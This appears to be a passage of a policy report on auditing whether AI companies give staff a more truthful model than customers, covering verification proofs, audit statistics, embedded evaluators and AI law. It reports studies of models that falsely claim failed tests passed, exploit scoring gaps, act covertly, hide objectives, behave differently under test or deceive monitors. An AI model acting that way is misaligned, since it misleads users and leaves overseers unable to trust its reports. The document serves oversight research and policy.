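Anthropic says Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so a proof about the weights would give the same result for both. It would also give the same result for an employee and a customer who used the same Claude model through the two builds of Claude Code, even though only the employee's prompt included the honesty rules.

A proof covers the system prompt only if the developer publishes the prompt, or commits to it separately and proves that the model read the committed text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to do this for hidden prompts and reasoning settings without changing a company's normal serving software. Song is an independent researcher, and the abstract gives a time for only one full proof, which took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights. The mathematical argument that the faster proofs don't reveal secret information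 is also unfinished, so the system is an early attempt rather than a working solution.

Classifiers and routers need commitments too. If a classifier sends a Fable request to Opus 4.8, a valid proof would identify Opus 4.8 as the model that answered. A customer who missed the notice in the app could then still learn of the switch, but the proof wouldn't show whether the classifier treats all customers alike. Enclaves suit this problem better because an attestation can cover any program the machine loads, including the classifier and the router.

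Whether a proof would have exposed Anthropic's invisible restrictions on Fable 5 depends on how Anthropic applied them. Steering vectors and add-on weights alter the computation, so an exact proof that the original Fable weights had produced the answer would have failed. A prompt change doesn't alter the weights, so only a commitment to the prompt would have exposed it.

As with Volkswagen's cars, proof that only one version exists also doesn't rule out different behaviour during tests.

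### Proving that no second model exists

A company could prove which model produced every public answer and still give its staff a different model. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, AI companies would publish a fingerprint for each model they release. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 would therefore have no public fingerprint. The article also says that no company, including Anthropic, currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

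An employee could ask for proof of which model produced each answer they receive at work, but a colleague might be using a different model. To rule out a second model, the company would need a complete account of what runs on its computers.

An inspector could use compute records, which list what each chip did and when, to add up the hours spent on training, research, customers and staff. They could then compare the total with the hours available across all the company's chips. A large secret training run would leave a noticeable gap, but a staff-only assistant might not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 employees each use a million output tokens a day, and one chip produces 1,000 tokens per second, or 86.4 million a day. The whole staff would need about 58 chips. If the company has 100,000 chips and its records are accurate to within 1 percent, as many as 1,000 could be unaccounted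 for, about 17 times as many as the assistant needs.

Totals are even less useful when the staff version differs from the public one by a system prompt or a small set of add-on weights, because both can then run on the same machines. Proofs of training don't solve this either. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves a single step of parameter-efficient fine-tuning in two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes. Such a proof shows that a declared step happened as described, but the company could have run other steps without declaring them.

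Each machine's secure hardware could sign a running log of the weights, add-ons and prompts it loads. An inspector could match the logs against a list of machines, compiled from purchase and electricity records, and re-run a random sample of the jobs. This would make it much harder to hide a second version on a listed machine, but it would not cover unlisted machines, which a company could rent from other firms. The list would have to be almost complete, because seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight.

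A company could more realistically prove a narrower claim, such as that every request from its employees' coding tool went to the same weights, prompt and filters that customers get. It would send all those requests through one server, commit to the log each day and let an auditor with access to the records check 300 of them at random. An engineer could still reach another model by a different route, but if most of the staff's daily work went through that server, the check would cover the version they mainly rely on.

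## Comparing the two versions from inside the company

An auditor inside the company can collect answers from the version staff actually use, which outside testers cannot do. Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of a staff version with the public one, but it would involve six steps:

1. List every model and configuration that employees and customers use.
2. Check the list against server logs and compute records.
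3. Run the same tasks on both versions.
4. Compare the prompts, the training records and, where possible, the models' internal signals.
5. Interview the people who built and use the two versions.
6. Publish the result without giving away trade secrets.

The list has to come first because a company with dozens of internal variants could otherwise offer the auditor one that hardly anyone uses.

### Finding out what staff use

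Each entry in the list should give the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the numerical precision, the filters, the fallback models and the tools. It should also give the dates of use and the number of employees using that configuration. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose some of this, such as whether an internal model is a fine-tuned variant of a public one, roughly how many employees can use it, and what share of in-house computing goes to internally deployed models. Each configuration's share of use would help the auditor most, because it shows which version employees mainly rely on.

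The auditor then draws a random sample of requests from employees' accounts and checks that each one went to a configuration on the list. The auditor needs the log's record of the weights, prompt and filters, but not the text of anyone's conversation.

Logs can leave out machines, and compute records are too coarse to reveal a small staff assistant. The auditor can partly fill these gaps by visiting randomly chosen employees and checking which model their tools contact. If 5 percent of staff use an unlisted version, 60 visits have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one user. If only 10 people out of 5,000 use it, the chance is about 11 percent. The visits would therefore probably find a better model used by most of the staff, but miss a secret one used by a few executives.

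### Measuring reliability

False claims of success are the easiest fault to score, because the auditor can compare the model's report with the record of what it did. The auditor gives both versions tasks such as repairing a program, some of them impossible, and counts the final reports that say a check passed when it failed or was skipped. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists a similar test, of whether models "conceal or misrepresent obstacles" that stop them from finishing a task.

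The auditor measures how well a model admits uncertainty by asking it questions with known answers and having it state how likely each of its answers is to be right. The score for each answer is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if the model was 90 percent sure and 0.36 if it was 60 percent sure. A right answer scores 0.01 at 90 percent and 0.16 at 60 percent, so the model also does worse if it hedges answers it should be sure of.

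The auditor measures flattery by asking each question twice, with the user's opinion reversed the second time, and counting how often the model changes its verdict to agree. To measure instruction-following, the auditor sets limits that a program can check, such as leaving a certain file alone, and counts the tasks on which the model breaks one.

Companies have already let outsiders test their models on similar things. In 2025, OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's Claude 4 models prioritised the right instructions when instructions conflicted and whether they recognised their own uncertainty, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Both companies also tested for sycophancy.

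For a fair comparison, both versions need the same files and permissions, but each should keep its usual prompt and settings, since these are part of what its users get. The graders shouldn't know which version wrote an answer.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI studied models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A comparison between two versions may therefore be more trustworthy than either version's exact score, unless one version recognises tests more readily than the other. The auditor can reduce this problem by including tasks from employees' and customers' recent work, with their permission.

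### How many tasks the audit needs

If each version gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per version for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' rates. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², in which 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and 0.842 sets the power.

If the false-claims rates are 29.5 and 16.7 percent, which roughly match the figures in the leaked Claude Code comment, the audit needs 7.85 × (0.208 + 0.139)/0.128², or about 170 tasks per version. To tell a success rate of 60 percent from one of 57 percent, it needs 7.85 × 0.485/0.0009, or about 4,200 per version. The number of tasks grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples it.

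The auditor can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for any model, and with separate sets one version may simply get more of them. With shared tasks, only those on which the versions disagree help to show which is better. If b is the share of tasks on which only the public version fails, and c is the share on which only the staff version fails, the number of tasks is

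n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose the staff version succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and the public version on 57 percent. On 9 percent of tasks only the public version fails, and on 6 percent only the staff version fails. The audit then needs 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009)/0.0009, or about 1,300 tasks instead of 4,200. The reduction depends on how often exactly one version fails, which the auditor can estimate from a small trial.

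| Rates to tell apart | Separate tasks, per version | Assumed disagreement | Same tasks for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims: 29.5% and 16.7% | 170 | 20% of tasks | 90 |
| False claims: 10% and 7% | 1,350 | 7% | 600 |
| False claims: 1.6% and 0.8% | 2,900 | 1.6% | 1,950 |
| Success: 60% and 57% | 4,200 | 15% | 1,300 |

Rare faults are hard to study even when one version has twice as many, as the comparison of 1.6 and 0.8 percent shows. Some current models may have rates this low. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often models exploited a gap in a scoring system instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The auditor can choose harder tasks to bring out more faults, but the rates will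 then overstate how often the faults occur in ordinary work.

If the two versions are identical and the four measures are independent, testing each measure at the 5 percent level gives about a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one false alarm. Testing each at the 1.25 percent level lowers that chance to about 5 percent, but raises the number of tasks needed from 170 to about 240.

Post-training can produce differences large enough to detect with far fewer tasks. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compared the reasoning model o3 with a version trained to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. An audit could detect that gap with about 60 tasks per version. Some rare but serious failures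 remained, and OpenAI cautioned that the retrained model may have behaved better partly because it was better at recognising tests.

### Prompts, training records and internal signals

If the versions differ, the auditor can look for the cause by swapping parts between them. Suppose the public version makes false claims on 20 percent of tasks and the staff version on 13 percent. The rate is 14 percent when the public weights run with the staff prompt, and 19 percent when the staff weights run with the public prompt. The prompt then accounts for about six of the seven points, and the company could give customers most of the benefit by using the staff prompt in the public version.

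Training records can show whether the company post-trained the versions separately, what behaviour it rewarded, and when it learned that one version was more truthful. Outsiders know little about this. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the research group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that inside information as a whole is worth only about two and a half months of foresight. But they consider knowledge of how companies train models to behave the most important part of it.

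An auditor with both sets of weights can also compare the models directly. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. If they don't, the auditor can subtract one set from the other to see which parts of the model changed. A small add-on from parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves a simple, recognisable pattern in this difference, but the auditor can't tell from the difference how the add-on changes the model's behaviour.

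Activations, the signals inside a model as it processes text, can reveal more about behaviour. The auditor feeds the same texts through both models and averages the difference at one layer:

d = (1/N) Σ [h_staff(xᵢ) − h_public(xᵢ)]

Here h is the list of signal values that a model produces for text xᵢ. Adding d to the public model's signals as it generates text can reveal what the staff model learned from its extra training. This works best if both models started from the same weights, because otherwise the same position in the two lists may represent different things.

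Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models' internal activations before and after narrow extra training in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). The models had 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers measured the difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the extra training. When they added this difference to a model's activations, the model wrote text resembling the examples used in that training. An auditor could therefore find a hint of the training's subject without guessing which questions to ask. But mixing ordinary text into the training examples removed most of the trace, so a developer's broad post-training would probably be harder to detect and interpret this way.

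Another experiment tested whether inside access helps auditors find a problem they don't know about. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its graders even where the graders were mistaken, and to conceal this aim. Three teams of auditors who had the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, while a fourth that could only send the model questions did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the training data may have helped the successful teams as much as the model's internal signals did.

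### Interviews

Documents may show that the company's internal version had an honesty rule that the customer version lacked, without explaining why. The auditor should ask engineers which version they use, what its tests showed, and who decided when customers would get it. Their answers can help distinguish a staged rollout from neglect or deliberate withholding, and lead the auditor to documents missing from the official list.

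Employees need to be able to talk privately with evaluators, and OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, falls short of this. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance may contact the evaluators, but the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, none of the embedded evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

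Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms thezvi quotes. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI against misunderstandings, but it could keep a true account out of the report if the only evidence is what several employees said. Staff may also be cautious because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration.

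### The access outsiders have had

Outside evaluators have gained steadily more access to AI companies since 2025. That October, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly undermine the company's work. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

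METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, for its review. METR can also disagree with Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's objections included the small sample and the framing of a survey of how staff used the model.

METR has also had people working inside the companies. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises were meant to find ways past the monitoring, so neither compared the models staff were using with the ones customers were using.

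Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post in which METR (2026) reported the results. The test shows that a developer can give an outsider two versions of a model to compare, but METR was studying dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, not whether employees got more truthful answers than customers.

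In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

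On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce (which studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal signals). METR's first assignment covers only misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

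The other two groups, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
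| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, including at least one internal-only model | No results about internal-only models |

Transluce's terms are the most revealing for comparing staff and public versions. It can test an internal-only model, but the agreement bars it from publishing its findings about that model. If the model were much more honest than the one on sale, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the unredacted report, but customers would not learn of the difference. Transluce also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

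Apollo's access is in dispute. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo believed OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could not draw conclusions about the full range of models that employees use.

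Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to allowing a comparison, but the evaluators are there to assess risk. No announced assignment at either company includes testing whether the staff version is more reliable than the public one.

### Publishing without giving away secrets

The companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two labs at once. It also reports that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not seek the right to approve the full text of reports, but normally redacts confidential information.

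An auditor comparing the two versions would need to reveal very little. The auditor could report, for example, that on 1,300 shared tasks the public version made false claims on 9.1 percent and the staff version on 8.8 percent. If the two versions' results differed on 6 percent of tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.0 to 1.6 points. A staff advantage of more than 1.6 points would therefore be unlikely. Readers could not learn this from a report that said only "no significant difference."

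The report should also give the date, the hashes of both versions, the kinds of task and a list of what the company refused to show. It doesn't need to include the architecture or training methods. If those details would help the analysis, the auditor can run it on the company's computers and take away only the results.

The auditor also needs to keep its tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could train for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A similar arrangement could let an auditor reuse the same tasks after an update.

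*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. If the company has described two named versions honestly, a short audit could establish that they behave alike. Concluding that staff have no third, undisclosed version would require an audit near the top of the scale, with regular unannounced visits and logs the company cannot rewrite.

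### Cost, independence and constant updates

The computing for a comparison is fairly cheap. Running 1,300 tasks on both versions takes 2,600 runs, which would cost $5,200 if each run produced 50,000 tokens at an assumed price of $40 per million. Checking every result by hand would take more than 430 hours at ten minutes each, so the auditor would probably have an AI model grade most of them and check a sample by hand. Reviewing training records and interviewing staff would add weeks of expert work. The total would still be a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but a small nonprofit would struggle to afford audits of several developers.

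An auditor paid by the company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of this arrangement and possible alternatives. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

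Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for its pilot. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so some independent evaluators can afford long investigations. But evaluators still depend on the companies for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. An evaluator that publishes unwelcome findings might not be invited back, at least until laws require audits. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that an evaluator can disagree and keep its access, although a finding that the company had withheld a more honest model from customers would be a much harder test.

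Developers may also change a prompt or a model every week, so a result can soon be out of date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version before release misses risks that arise during internal use. Such testing also misses version gaps, which may open and close long before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting internal models' benchmark scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. An auditor could follow that schedule for the full comparison and run a smaller set of tasks after each minor change. Anthropic has already promised to run a broad set of evaluations whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it could add an auditor's tasks to that set.

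Weekly tests would produce some false alarms even if the versions never differed, so the auditor should use a stricter threshold and repeat any positive result on new tasks before reporting it.

The company should also keep a copy of every version that a large share of its staff has used. When an internal model goes on sale, the auditor can run the same tasks on the archived copy and the released product. The results would show whether the model became more or less truthful between internal use and release, and the training records could help explain why.

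## What laws and company policies require developers to disclose

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't require a developer to tell customers how the model its staff use differs from the public one. They do require reports about models that staff use, but these mostly concern the risk of a disaster and go to regulators. The Claude Code leak offers a test case for each law. Would a company have to tell anyone if it gave staff and customers the same weights, but only the staff prompt included rules on honest reporting?

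### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

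*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so giving it to staff doesn't trigger a report. The report must include the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a system card with this information is enough. The developer doesn't have to report how often the model misstates its own work.

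A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials who need the information may see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to publish anything about the summaries.

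The summaries would also leave out most reliability problems, because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The term covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. False reports of success that cost customers $2 billion through millions of small losses wouldn't meet this definition, because no single incident would have caused the damage.

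The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and these include some cases of dishonesty. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the incident counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that wrote a cover story to fool its monitors might qualify, but a coding assistant that claimed a failed test had passed would not.

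SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. A company that falsely claimed its staff and customers used the same version of a model would break this rule only if the claim concerned one of those subjects.

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) has nearly the same definitions and duties as California's law. Developers send their summaries of internal risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless it agrees to another schedule. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for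 a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the law doesn't give customers a right to sue.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the New York office every two years, or sooner if the information changes. It lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not its models. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can make rules, so it might be able to require a list of the model versions that staff use. A developer might challenge that requirement, because the rest of the provision seems to be about identifying the company. From 2028, the office's annual report may include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, provided this doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. New York therefore has a possible route to public disclosure that California lacks.

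In the test case, neither state would require the company to disclose the honesty rules, because adding a paragraph to the staff prompt doesn't deploy a new model or create a catastrophic risk. The laws are more likely to require the company to disclose a much more capable internal model, but the disclosure would be in a confidential summary.

### Three gaps in regulation

Kwon and Casper compared these two laws with the EU's rules and a proposed US federal law and found three weaknesses in how they treat internal deployment.

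Both states require large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", so a company could describe months of everyday use as testing. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights, but its ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

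The laws also rely on assessments at fixed times, or on developers to decide when a change is large enough to report. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March, its capabilities may be very different, but the company owes no update if it considers each change minor. Brief differences between the internal and public versions are even easier to miss. Anthropic's staff tested the word limit for Claude Code for several weeks before customers got it, and a test that short could easily fall between two quarterly reports.

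The third weakness is that regulators depend on the company or its employees to learn about internal products, whereas they can learn about public ones from users, researchers and journalists. The two states receive summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither law sets up an independent check. A power to request more information is of limited use when regulators don't know which systems exist, and New York's register will identify companies but not their systems.

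Kwon and Casper suggest several remedies, including reports with the underlying data, records that regulators can inspect, and duties that depend on what a system does rather than what the company calls it. They note that nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site. They acknowledge that rules based on what a system does rely on companies' own accounts, while a measurable threshold, such as the total computing a model has used in operation, may miss risky systems. It would also miss the test case, since an extra paragraph in the prompt hardly changes the amount of computing. All these remedies would give regulators more information about dangerous systems, but they would reveal a more honest staff version only if the rules also required companies to report on honesty.

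### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Companies can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Signatories must send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California's requirement to publish.

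*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes Measure 7.1 of the code, which comes closer to the test case than anything in the American laws. The measure requires signatories to describe how they have used the model, including to develop and evaluate other models. They must also describe the versions that are on the market "and/or used", including how those versions differ in their systemic risks and in the measures against those risks. A developer would therefore probably have to report a helpful-only version that its researchers used, or a staff version without the public classifiers.

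Under Measure 7.1, a developer would have to report that its staff use a more honest version of a model only if the difference affected systemic risk. The developer could argue that false reports about spreadsheets don't affect it, but that would be harder to argue about AI research assistants that mislead the people supervising them. So the AI Office could learn about some reliability gaps, but customers still wouldn't.

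This works for a staff variant of a model that is already on the market. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that the developer uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers who place an AI system on the market or put it into service. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo argues that most internal models are covered anyway:

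1. The definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". A developer that gives an AI system to staff in a European office arguably does this.
2. To be useful at work, a model generally needs tools, permissions and other software, which make it part of an AI system.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, states that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

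The main objection is that "placing on the market" naturally suggests offering something to others. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. And Recital 97 itself makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. This exception might cover an assistant that books meeting rooms, but it would be harder to apply to a model that writes much of a company's product code.

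Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that a provider develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. AI companies might claim that their internal research assistants qualify. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrower, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps build the next commercial model would not. He concedes that scale is an imperfect guide, since scientific projects can be very large, as the Large Hadron Collider is.

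Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a system enters service. Pistillo reads this as covering the work that produces a model, so the exemption would end when staff start using the model. Kwon and Casper raise the problem that a model can move gradually from experiment to daily use, which would make it hard to tell when the exemption ends.

Pistillo's reading has good support in the text, at least for models built into tools that European staff use, but he treats the question as open. Kwon and Casper write that for internal-only systems, the AI Office would mainly get the company's general safety framework, because the detailed Model Report is due when a model goes on the market. But if an internal model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97, the detailed report should be due as well.

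### Audits and consumer law

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Regular audits would address a weakness in the New York law, which lost its third-party audit requirement before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Whether an audit would reveal a gap between the staff and public versions of a model depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who only checks that a company follows its own safety framework has no reason to count false reports in each version.

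Consumer law is broader in that it covers ordinary commercial harm. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission generally considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. EU law also bans misleading claims and the omission of important information that consumers need.

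Keeping a better version for staff isn't deceptive in itself. A carmaker doesn't have to sell its engineers' prototype, and customers don't usually assume they are getting it. The legal risk for an AI developer comes from what it tells customers. It could mislead them by advertising "the same assistant our own engineers use" when the engineers' version has extra honesty rules, or by presenting a special version's test scores as the product's. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 mentioned an experimental version, which would have helped Meta defend itself against a claim of deception, but a disclosure that few readers notice may not correct the impression a headline gives.

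The Federal Trade Commission can demand a company's internal documents once it opens an investigation, but it needs a reason to open one. It sued Volkswagen in 2016 over its "clean diesel" advertising, for example, after other people had discovered the software that cheated emissions tests. Consumer law is therefore better at punishing AI developers who deceive the public about keeping a better-tuned model for themselves than at discovering that they have one.

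| Instrument | Relevant information | Who receives it | Would it reveal a more honest staff version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Very unlikely |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same summaries | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Very unlikely, unless the office asks for more |
| EU Code of Practice | Uses of the model, and how its versions differ in systemic risk | AI Office | Possibly, if the difference affects systemic risk |
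| Consumer law | Evidence of misleading claims | Regulators and courts, once a case begins | Only if someone already suspects deception |

### What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers often acknowledge internal use in their 2026 system cards. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Anthropic also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and OpenAI mentions internal use of a version of GPT-5.5 that was not yet final in that model's card. Pistillo also cites a METR estimate that companies' best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

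Anthropic disclosed more about Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues note that it described a 24-hour period of alignment testing before wide internal use, and reported that staff said the model made them about four times as productive on average. This is useful evidence about timing and capability, but customers also need to know how truthful each snapshot staff used was compared with the model available to customers at the time. They can't learn this from a card that gives results mainly for the final snapshot.

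The companies' own safety policies also call for some reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company's risk reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public ones, and the August report on Model 2 is an example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability. A staff version that was more honest but no more capable or dangerous would meet neither condition.

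*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, sets out a standard from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. It offers a single report format that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU code. It recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would generally let the report focus on the most capable or riskiest model. That is sensible for preventing disasters, but the reports would leave out a small change that made the staff version of a model more truthful.

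Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI has published prompts for its chatbot, Grok. Readers can see what each company tells the public version to do and notice when the wording changes. But publishing the customer prompt would not have revealed Claude Code's employee-only honesty rules.

### The proposed disclosure table

Charnock and colleagues wrote 15 questions that developers should answer about the models they use for important internal work. They intend the questions for both public documents, such as system cards, and confidential reports to regulators.

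| Category | What developers would disclose | What this could show about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; how their capabilities diverge; scores on a few public benchmarks; the share of internal computing that runs them | Whether staff have a separately tuned version |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; how much of their work on the training pipeline a human expert reviews | How much harm a false report could do |
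| Safety measures | Monitoring and other protections; how the company has tested them; scores on tests of misalignment and ease of monitoring | Whether the internal model's written reasoning is a faithful account, among other things |
| Governance | Banned uses; staff policies; behaviour the company watches for; how it reviews its practices; who has access | How many employees use the version |

The first question is whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, or is a fine-tuned or distilled variant. A truthful answer would reveal any separate post-training, but not what it changed. In the test case, where only the prompts differ, a company could truthfully answer that staff and customers use the same model.

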